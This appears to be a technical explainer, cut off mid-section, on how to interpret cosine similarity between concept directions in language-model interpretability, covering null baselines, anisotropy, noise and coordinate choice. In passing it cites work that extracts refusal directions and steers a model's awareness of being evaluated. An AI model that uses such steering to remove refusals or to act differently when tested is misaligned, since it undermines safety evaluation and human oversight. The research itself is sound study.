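# Interpreting cosine similarity between representation directions in interpretability research

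## What does the cosine between two representation directions measure?

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Interpretability researchers use it to compare directions that they take to represent concepts. For example, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports an average cosine of about 0.1 between a direction for harmful requests and a direction for refusal in the chat model Llama2, and infers that the two cause refusals in different ways. The conclusions such a number can support depend first on what the two vectors are, because the formula accepts any two vectors with the same number of entries.

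### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes an input. Each layer has its own activation space, which is the space of all such vectors at that layer.

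Transformer layers add to the vector they receive and do not replace it. In the notation of Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, the vector $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ at token position $i$ enters layer $l$ and goes through two additions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

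The attention step (Attn) brings in information from this position and earlier ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. The running sum is the residual stream, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and takes its dot product with the unembedding vector stored for each token in the vocabulary. These dot products are the token scores, or logits, from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token.

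### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. An early sign of it came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction separates male words from female ones. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 149 new papers using the term in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

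The survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features that way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle on which several models place the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to another concept or another model. So "the direction for X" is shorthand for a direction found with particular data at a particular layer of a particular model.

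### Ways of obtaining a direction

The simplest recipe needs two sets of texts, one with a property and one without it. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation $h$ at a fixed layer, averages within each set and subtracts:

$$\Delta\mu = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{property}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no property}].$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts, computes it from 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. A linear probe is a classifier that uses the same labelled data to learn to predict the label from a dot product $w \cdot h$. Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ to fit the labels, and the trained $w$ serves as the direction.

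A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector's dot product with the activation determines how strongly the feature fires, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation.

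Unembedding vectors can be read directly from the model's weights. For a concept with two values, such as male and female, researchers subtract the unembedding vector of a word with one value from that of its counterpart with the other. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the framework of Park and colleagues, in which the concept has an unembedding representation if these differences are all positive multiples of one vector.

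Gradients are the last common source of representation directions. The gradient of an output, such as one token's score, with respect to an activation is a vector. Its dot product with a small change in the activation gives the change in the output, to first order. Each gradient is specific to one input. The Jacobian lens averages such derivatives over prompts and token positions to get a single vector per vocabulary token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applies this lens to a multilingual model.

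### Reading and writing

These vectors are used to read from activations or write to them. Reading means taking the vector's dot product with an activation to get a score. In writing, the network or an experimenter adds the vector to an activation, which changes what later layers receive. Probe weights, SAE encoder vectors, unembedding vectors and gradients are used for reading, while SAE decoder vectors and steering vectors are used for writing. A difference-in-means vector can be used for both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses one to score how test-like a prompt looks to the model, then adds it during generation to change what the model writes about being tested.

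A direction used to detect a concept can also be added to a model's activations to steer it, but a direction that detects well may steer poorly. Wu and colleagues found that probes and differences in means detected concepts about equally well, with average scores of 0.940 and 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. As steering vectors, probes scored 0.098 and differences in means scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2.

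Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a reason. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance, which records how much examples of the same class differ from one another, and in which dimensions. The Fisher discriminant,

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

is the direction whose scores best separate the two classes relative to the spread inside each class. It gives little weight to dimensions where same-class examples already vary a lot, even if the class means differ there too. The best detector therefore tilts away from the line along which the classes actually differ. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions running from a regularised version of this discriminant to the plain difference in means, and tested it for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases the best reader lay nearer the discriminant end and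 the best writer nearer the difference in means. How much this matters depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment it steered about as well.

### The formula, and an example in two dimensions

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, $u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i$. The length of a vector is $\|u\| = \sqrt{u \cdot u}$. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths:

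$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Suppose that in a two-dimensional activation space, the examples with a property differ on average from those without it by $\Delta\mu = (2, 1)$. Within each class, the activations have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of $\Delta\mu$ by the variance on its axis, which gives $w = (0.5, 1)$. The dot product of $\Delta\mu$ and $w$ is 2, and the product of their lengths is $\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{1.25} = 2.5$, so their cosine is $2 / 2.5 = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees. Both vectors come from the same examples of the same concept at the same layer, so the cosine is below 1 only because they were computed by different methods.

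The meaning of the 0.8 depends on how the two vectors are used. If $\Delta\mu$ is added to activations and $w$ scores them by dot product, then adding $\Delta\mu$ to any activation raises its score by exactly 2. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, the increase equals the cosine, 0.8. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison when it measures how well steering directions align with the output direction of the token they should promote. At the last layer used for steering, the alignment was 1.5 to 1.9 times stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

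If both vectors are added to activations, the cosine measures the fraction of one vector's length that lies along the other. At a cosine of 0.8, adding a vector of length 1 along $w$ is the same as adding a vector of length 0.8 along $\Delta\mu$ and another of length 0.6 at right angles to it.

A natural way to compare two readers is to check whether their scores rise and fall together. The cosine equals the correlation between the scores only if the activations vary equally in all directions. In the example the activations do not, so the two scores correlate at about 0.86 within a class, while the cosine is 0.80.

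An SAE feature reads with its encoder direction and writes with its decoder direction, so it can match one feature by encoder and a different one by decoder. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the features of two SAEs both ways. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but a smaller group matched different features by encoder and by decoder.

### What the cosine discards

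Cosine ignores length by design, so doubling $\Delta\mu$ to $(4, 2)$ leaves it at 0.8. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives the usual justification: a vector's orientation carries the meaning and its length only the intensity, and activations in common transformer designs grow longer with depth, which would distort a comparison by distance. But length can also carry information. Yoo and colleagues extracted an "Assistant Axis", the difference between a model's average activation in its default role and its average while playing other characters, in 31 languages. The Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, but it was also the longest (28.25 against 23.17 for English), so the default state and the played characters lay further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Whether length matters depends on the experiment. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs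 a Group Action* (2026) gives the example of a vector whose length affects the outcome when researchers add it to activations at full length, but not when they normalise it and project it out, because projection depends only on the line it spans.

The cosine preserves sign, but the sign often reflects only a labelling choice. Heidari and colleagues subtract evaluation-like prompts from deployment-like ones, so they must steer with negative strengths to make a model talk more about being tested. Subtracting in the opposite order would give the same axis, but a direction whose cosine with theirs is −1. For this reason, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a study of how concept directions change with depth, uses absolute values throughout. Henry states that this makes a complete reversal of a direction look like no change.

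The cosine also doesn't measure when a direction is active. Two SAE decoder vectors can be nearly parallel even if one feature fires on most tokens and the other rarely fires. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that the cosine shows that two features write in similar directions, but doesn't test whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other. Two features can each have a low cosine with a third and still make it fire together, because their sum moves the activation to where the third one fires. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a small angle predicts a similar effect.

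### Claims that rest on cosines

Cosine similarity takes little compute, even for large sets of directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed the cosines between all pairs of 1,036 concept vectors and used a graph of nearest neighbours by cosine to sort the concepts into 25 families. Most claims that papers draw from single cosines are of four kinds.

- Same concept. Yoo and colleagues compared each language's Assistant Axis with the English one and found cosines from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish), against 0.969 between two separate English runs; they conclude that the model has no single assistant representation across languages.
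- Independent concepts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls harm "separately encoded from refusal", citing a cosine of 0.16 along with how well the harm direction detects harmful requests.
- A concept kept, or not kept, across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) treats an SAE feature at one layer as the counterpart of whichever feature at another layer has the decoder vector with the highest cosine.
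- A concept kept after fine-tuning. In the Olmo3 models, Heidari and colleagues found cosines of at least 0.998 between the evaluation-awareness directions of successive post-training stages, but only 0.72 and 0.83 (for the smaller and larger model) between those stages and the base model.

Readings under the second heading can diverge widely. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares a harm direction with a refusal direction, finds cosines at 0.76 to 0.97 of their ceiling, and uses the harm direction as a stand-in for the refusal one. The two papers' results need not contradict each other, because they study different models and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice* takes its harm direction from the instruction and its refusal direction from the later decision position. But they do show that "the cosine between harm and refusal" is not one quantity.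 *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), which compares the directions for two categories of refused request, falls in between. It treats a cosine of 0.252, about 75 degrees, as evidence that the directions are distinct, but adds that an angle alone does not establish that they act independently.

Cosines between a base model's directions and its fine-tuned version's also depend on which layers are compared. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports cosines of 0.94–0.97 between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models for a rhetorical direction when it picks the best match across all pairs of layers. When it uses the layer that works best for the tuned model in both models, the cosines are 0.17–0.46.

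COSMIC, Siu and colleagues' method for finding a refusal direction, uses cosine similarity between activations to choose among candidate directions. It computes one difference-in-means candidate for each layer at each of the last five token positions before the reply. For each candidate, it adds the vector while the model processes harmless prompts and measures the cosine between the resulting average activation and the average from harmful prompts. It also removes the candidate's component while the model processes harmful prompts and measures the cosine with the average from harmless ones. After filtering out candidates that come from late layers or have strong side effects, it selects the one with the highest sum of the two cosines. In standard settings, the chosen directions steered refusal as well as those from earlier methods that inspect the model's output text.

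The cosines in COSMIC compare whole activations, which behave differently from directions. Suppose the average harmful activation is $(10, 1)$ and the average harmless one is $(10, -1)$. Their cosine is 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate, although the second coordinate separates them completely. The difference in means, $(0, 2)$, removes the shared part. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-27B-IT, where harmful and harmless prompts produced activations with unusually high cosines, and they suspected that a good refusal direction would be very hard to extract from that model.

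## How large must a cosine be to differ from chance?

Researchers have taken cosines of 0.1, 0.16 and 0.25 as evidence that two directions are separate. Judging whether these values differ from chance requires a null distribution, the distribution of cosines expected between unrelated directions. Its width depends on the number of dimensions and on how evenly activations spread across them, and its centre is not always zero.

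### Two random directions

The simplest null takes two independent directions, each equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions. Since no direction is special, one of them can serve as the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then $v_1$, the first entry of the other unit vector $v$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squared entries of $v$ add up to 1 and all have the same average, so

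$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \mathbb{E}[v_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\cos) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For $d = 4096$, a common residual stream width, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/64$, or about 0.016. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angle $\theta$ between them has a density proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, which is already close to a normal curve around 90 degrees when $d$ is 5. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs therefore have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

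Many papers judge cosines against the standard deviation for random directions, about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, count a cosine as above chance when it exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.03 in their models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero, for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. That is correct at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560 a cosine of 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction is more than six standard deviations from zero, far too large for two random directions. Papers that report absolute cosines need a different reference point, because the average absolute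 cosine between random directions is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, not zero.

A single random direction is a poor control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same null to gradients over all of a model's trained parameters, where $d$ is very large and cosines are tiny. One random vector, compared with the gradients of many test items, had a mean cosine of $2.86 \times 10^{-6}$, with a 95% interval from $1.63 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.06 \times 10^{-6}$. The interval excludes zero even though the vector is random, probably because the items' gradients resemble one another, so one draw shifts all the cosines the same way. Repeated draws show how large these shifts can be, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses 200 random directions for its baseline.

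### The best match among many

A researcher who searches for the closest match needs the null distribution of the largest cosine. Among $N$ random directions, the largest cosine with a fixed direction is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}},$$

a slight overestimate. For 50,000 candidates in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.07. This is the chance level for matching sparse-autoencoder features across layers by their decoder vectors, if the dictionary has about that many features.

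The search is even larger when someone looks for the closest pair in a whole set, since 50,000 directions form 1.25 billion pairs. In high dimensions, the angles between different pairs of random directions behave almost as if they were independent. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) proves this for any fixed number of vectors. The set therefore offers about 1.25 billion chances for a high cosine. The limit law that Cai and colleagues derive for the smallest angle puts the largest cosine among 50,000 random directions at about 0.10.

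These thresholds are still low because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. In 50 dimensions, the closest of 50,000 random directions to a given target typically has a cosine above 0.5 with it.

### Anisotropy and the effective dimension

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) describes broad agreement that language-model activations are highly anisotropic, meaning that their variance differs greatly between directions. A few dimensions have much higher variance than the rest. Directions computed from such activations tend to lie along those dimensions, so their cosines spread more widely than $1/\sqrt{d}$.

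The correction follows from a short calculation. Let $S$ be a covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that give the variance along each principal axis. If $u$ and $v$ are independent vectors with mean zero and covariance $S$, their dot product has mean square $\mathrm{tr}(S^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and each has an average squared length of $\mathrm{tr}\,S = \sum_i \lambda_i$. Dividing gives

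$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}.$$

$D$, the effective dimension, equals $d$ when all the eigenvalues are equal and falls towards 1 as one grows much larger than the rest. If a single coordinate out of 4,096 accounts for 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, $D$ drops to 98 and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to about 0.1. The approximation somewhat overestimates the standard deviation when one dimension dominates. With 50 effective dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.14, so a cosine of 0.25 is within two standard deviations of zero.

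Whether a cosine differs from chance can depend on which of the two nulls is used. Zeng and colleagues extract steering vectors for peaceful versus chaotic scenes from text and from images. In UniAR, one of the models they study, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.14, which they report as nine standard deviations above the random baseline. If the vectors effectively varied in only 50 dimensions, it would be one standard deviation above. The cosine for colour, 0.60, would still be more than four standard deviations above.

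In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the null distribution of cosines can widen in a real model. They took a steering vector against sycophancy (agreeing with the user's mistakes) from layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and computed its cosine with 320 random directions. The standard deviation was 0.014. When they instead drew the 320 directions at random from within the eight dimensions where activations varied most, the standard deviation was 0.338, and five per cent of the cosines were above 0.57. The expected standard deviation for a vector lying entirely inside those eight dimensions is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, so this steering vector must lie almost entirely inside them.

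Estimating $D$ takes a lot of data. A covariance matrix computed from $n$ activations has at most $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the estimate of $D$ cannot exceed $n-1$, even if the true value is higher. Rudman and Eickhoff show the problem with an isotropy score. Their score, IsoScore*, simplifies to $(D-1)/(d-1)$. They tested it on a 768-dimensional distribution with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four dimensions and 1 in the rest. There $D$ is 666, and the formula gives 0.87, close to the 0.86 they report. When the sample was not much larger than the number of dimensions, an earlier version of the score was far too low. Blending the sample's covariance with one from a larger sample largely fixed this. Underestimating $D$ makes the null too wide, so related directions can look unrelated.

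A cosine near the random baseline does not establish that two directions are independent. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* fits directions that predict which of two replies people prefer. The directions from two datasets have a cosine of only 0.033, but the scores they assign correlate at 0.610. A small shared component is enough to produce this correlation if activations vary a lot along it. Whitening rescales activations to have equal variance in all directions, but it also changes the cosine being tested.

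### The common mean and the very large coordinates

Early studies measured anisotropy by the average cosine between randomly chosen activations. Rudman and Eickhoff report that a 2019 study by Ethayarajh found this average approached 1 in BERT and GPT-2 and concluded that activations occupy a narrow cone. Rudman and Eickhoff object that the average cosine reflects the mean of the activations, not their covariance. It approaches 1 whenever the mean is far from the origin and is 0 whenever the mean is zero, whatever the shape of the distribution.

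A vector common to all activations raises the cosine between them. If each activation is a common vector $m$ plus independent variation with covariance $S$, two activations have an expected cosine of about $\|m\|^2 / (\|m\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,S)$. The size of this effect varies widely among current models. For pairs of activations from the same modality (two from text or two from images), Zeng and colleagues found average cosines of 0.75 and 0.74 in UniAR, about 0.5 in Liquid and 0.36 to 0.45 in Emu3.5. By the formula above, the common vector makes up about three quarters of the squared length of a typical UniAR activation. After Zeng and colleagues rescaled activations to unit length and subtracted a centre, the averages fell to between 0.07 and 0.18.

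Cosines between raw activations need their own baseline, because the vector that the activations have in common can make 0.7 an ordinary value. Differences in means don't have this problem, since the common vector cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Many models also have a few very large coordinates. These cancel too if they have nearly the same value on every input, but any that vary between inputs stay in the difference and lower the effective dimension.

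The spread of activations can also differ from one word to another. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* that BERT's vectors for frequent words cover a larger region than those for rare words, so cosines between uses of a frequent word are lower. A single cosine threshold for all words, tuned on the dataset's training examples, was systematically wrong for some of them. For the most frequent words, it classified 25% of pairs of uses as having the same meaning, while people judged that 54% did.

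### Directions that share a baseline

Many studies measure several concepts against one reference set, such as neutral text. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the mean activations of two unrelated concepts and $c$ is the mean of the reference set. All three vary independently around a common centre with the same total variance $\sigma^2$. The dot product of the two directions is

$$(a-c)\cdot(b-c) = a\cdot b - a\cdot c - c\cdot b + c\cdot c.$$

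The first three terms average zero and the last averages $\sigma^2$. Each direction has an expected squared length of $2\sigma^2$, so the expected cosine is about $\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2) = 0.5$. The two concepts are unrelated, but their directions are similar because both point away from $c$. Adding dimensions only brings the cosine closer to 0.5.

A broader reference removes most of the effect. If $c$ is the mean of $K$ other unrelated concepts, its variance is $\sigma^2/K$ and the expected cosine is $1/(K+1)$, or about 0.01 for 100 concepts. Biologists have found the same bias in experiments that alter genes in single cells and subtract one control group's average. *Diversity by Design* (2025) found in simulations that a biased control makes the effects of different alterations look alike, and suggests using all the altered cells as the reference.

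Subtracting the mean of a small set from its own members causes the opposite error, pushing their cosines below zero on average. For $K$ unrelated concepts, the expected cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, which is $-1/3$ for four concepts and exactly −1 for two. Zeng and colleagues' centring has this effect because they subtract the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, which puts the two means on opposite sides of the new origin. In UniAR, the average cosine between a text activation and an image activation goes from 0.65 to −0.17, and the negative sign comes from the choice of centre.

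*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) extracts directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise from Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction is computed by subtracting the same mean over neutral recordings. At layer 24, the angry and happy directions have a cosine of 0.69. Because the directions share this baseline, the natural comparison for that cosine is closer to 0.5 than to 0.

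Kuli also projected out the direction that the four emotions most share, and the cosine between angry and happy fell to −0.56. After this projection, some weighted sum of the four remainders must equal zero, so negative cosines between them are expected. The −0.56 therefore doesn't mean that angry and happy are opposites.

### How noise lowers a cosine

Estimation error works in the other direction. A difference in means from a limited sample is the true difference $\delta$ plus noise $\varepsilon$. In a space with many effective dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$ and to the noise in any other estimate. It adds length without adding agreement. The reliability of the estimate,

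$$r = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + \|\varepsilon\|^2},$$

is the cosine to expect between two independent estimates of the same direction at that sample size. For two different directions with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

Two noisy copies of one direction, each with $r = 0.5$, have a cosine of 0.5. Someone who compares this cosine with 1 could wrongly conclude that the copies represent different concepts.

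Reliability depends heavily on sample size. With $n$ examples in each class, the squared sampling error $\|\varepsilon\|^2$ is about $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)/n$, where $S$ is the covariance within a class. If the squared distance between the class means is a twentieth of $\mathrm{tr}(S)$, then 72 examples per class give a reliability of 0.64, and 720 give 0.95.

Researchers can estimate $r$ by splitting the examples into two halves, computing the direction in each and taking the cosine. Each half contains twice the noise of the full sample, so this cosine is too low as a measure of the full estimate. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

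$$r = \frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1 + r_{1/2}}.$$

By the Spearman-Brown formula, a split-half cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a full-sample reliability of 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this formula and the attenuation formula for correlations between models' patterns of accuracy changes across questions. Given its reliabilities on one benchmark, a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as at least 0.22. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the split-half method to directions. It splits patients into halves to estimate a ceiling for the cosine between a false-negative direction and a false-positive direction, then compares the measured cosine with that ceiling instead of with 1.

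The correction can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low cosine. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine of 0.09. The image vector is among the less stable ones, for which Zeng and colleagues report split-half cosines between 0.45 and 0.84. They report at least 0.91 for the text vectors. Even using the lowest value for each vector, the correction raises the cosine to only about 0.12.

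In Kuli's data, correcting for unreliability makes some emotions look more similar. When the data were split into two halves with different speakers, the angry direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other, and 0.60 with surprise. For the happy direction, these cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. If surprise is about as reliable as the other two, its corrected cosines with them are above 0.9. A shared neutral baseline alone would give a true cosine of 0.5, which would have measured only about 0.3 here, so the baseline can't account for all of the similarity. Sadness, measured against the same neutral recordings, had a cosine with itself that was 0.58 higher than its highest cosine with any other emotion. Kuli also compared these values with cosines from all ten speakers and attributed roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared voices.

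Comparing split halves reveals only errors that differ between the halves. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) compares two halves of the altered cells but subtracts the same control mean from both, so error in that mean counts as agreement. The paper therefore treats the result only as a check on sampling precision. A stricter test compared independent guides, the molecules that direct the alteration to a gene. With effect size held fixed, the paper's coherence score did not predict whether two guides for the same gene agreed in direction (correlation 0.006 over 104 genes).

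### Which control answers which problem

A cosine of 0.25 can be tested for whether the two directions are more aligned than unrelated ones, and for whether they are less aligned than two estimates of the same direction. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) runs a permutation test for each when it compares directions across languages. A claim that two concepts are distinct needs the second test. Both tests can give a significant result for the same cosine.

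| Control | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Is the cosine larger than between arbitrary directions in $d$ dimensions? | Anisotropy; a shared baseline |
| Covariance-matched directions | Is it larger than between arbitrary directions concentrated in the same dimensions? | A shared baseline; error in the estimated covariance |
| Shuffled labels | Does the result depend on which examples have which label? | Shuffled directions can stay close to the real one |
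| Split halves | How high could the cosine be with this much noise? | Errors common to both halves |
| Bootstrap intervals | How much would the cosine change with another sample? | Errors common to all resamples; a downward bias |

A researcher can make a covariance-matched direction by multiplying a random vector by the square root of $S$. If the study has directions for many unrelated concepts, the cosines between them give a more direct null distribution, which also includes the effect of any baseline that all the directions share.

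Shuffling labels can give a misleading baseline. Luo and colleagues built their steering vector by averaging the differences in activation within pairs of contrasting examples. For the shuffled version, they flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging. The shuffled vectors should have been unrelated to the original, but their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter of them were above 0.5. This happens because the individual differences already lie largely along one line, so a sum with random signs still lies mostly along that line, pointing one way or the other. Adding more pairs does not help, because the component along the line and the total length shrink at the same rate. Over 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Luo and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the shuffling test,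 but it means the test does not compare the vector with unrelated directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports cosines of 0.004 and −0.011 after flipping labels on its two datasets, but two values near zero are little evidence of how wide the distribution is.

Permuting the group labels of whole directions can test whether two groups cluster separately, but with few directions the p-value cannot be very small. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to two directions that change a model's risk-taking and five that change how it describes its own risk-taking. In four models, cosines were 0.35 to 0.53 higher within the groups than between them. But there are only 21 ways to divide seven directions into groups of two and five, so the smallest possible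 p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. All four models had this p-value, and Kocielnik and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence.

A bootstrap interval comes from drawing examples with replacement, recomputing both directions and repeating this many times. If the data contain several clips per speaker or several records per patient, each draw should take a whole speaker or patient, since examples from the same source share errors. Resampling also adds more noise to directions that are already noisy. For two noisy estimates of the same direction, each with $r = 0.5$, the observed cosine is 0.5, but the resampled cosines centre on about 0.33. The resampled cosines vary little in a space with many effective dimensions, so an uncorrected interval can exclude both the observed value and the true cosine of 1.

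## Does the cosine depend on the coordinates?

The cosine between two vectors depends on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of both gives $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their dot product is 8 and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, with a cosine of −0.8.

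A model can compute the same outputs in all three cases. Suppose a later layer reads this space by taking the dot product of each activation with $w = (3, 2)$, which gives the activation $(1, 1)$ a score of 5. If the first coordinate of every activation is tripled, $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 1)$. Dividing the first entry of $w$ by 3 gives $(1, 2)$, and the score is still 5. If every reading vector is adjusted this way, all the scores stay the same, and so does everything the model computes from them.

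### Every cosine presupposes an inner product

The same compensation works for any invertible matrix $A$, not only for rescaling:

$$h' = Ah, \qquad w' = A^{-\top}w, \qquad w' \cdot h' = w \cdot h.$$

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Every inner product has the form $\langle u, v\rangle_M = u^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product uses $M = I$. The cosine between $Au$ and $Av$ under the dot product equals the cosine between $u$ and $v$ under the inner product with $M = A^\top A$. Tripling the first of two coordinates therefore has the same effect on the cosine as using $M = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ with the original coordinates. A researcher who computes a cosine from the stored numbers with the dot product has chosen $M = I$, usually without saying so.

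*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes a further problem with comparing a steering vector, which changes activations, with a probe, which measures them. A steering vector transforms by $A$ and a probe by $A^{-\top}$, so they are different kinds of object even though a computer stores both as lists of $d$ numbers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference in means $(2, 1)$ and the Fisher discriminant $(0.5, 1)$ had a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the first coordinate of the activations changes these vectors to $(6, 1)$ and $(1/6, 1)$. Adding the first vector still raises the probe's score by 2, but the cosine falls to 0.32.

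The method that produces a direction can also depend on the coordinates. Many probes depend on them because their training penalises long weight vectors, and length depends on the scale of each coordinate. A difference in means doesn't have this problem, since recomputing it after the change gives $A\,\Delta\mu$, the old vector in new coordinates. Unequal rescaling also changes the effective dimension $D$, which sets the width of the null distribution for anisotropic activations. It doesn't change whether one direction lies in the span of several others.

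### Embeddings trained by dot product

Recommender systems show how training can leave the choice of coordinates open. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed a model that predicts which items a user will choose. The data matrix $X$ has a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model approximates $X$ by $XAB^\top$. A row of $B$ is an item's embedding. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of $A$ for the items the user has already chosen, and the predicted score is the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings.

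Steck and colleagues compared two training objectives. Both minimise the prediction error, but they penalise large values differently:

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\|AB^\top\|^2,$$

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right).$$

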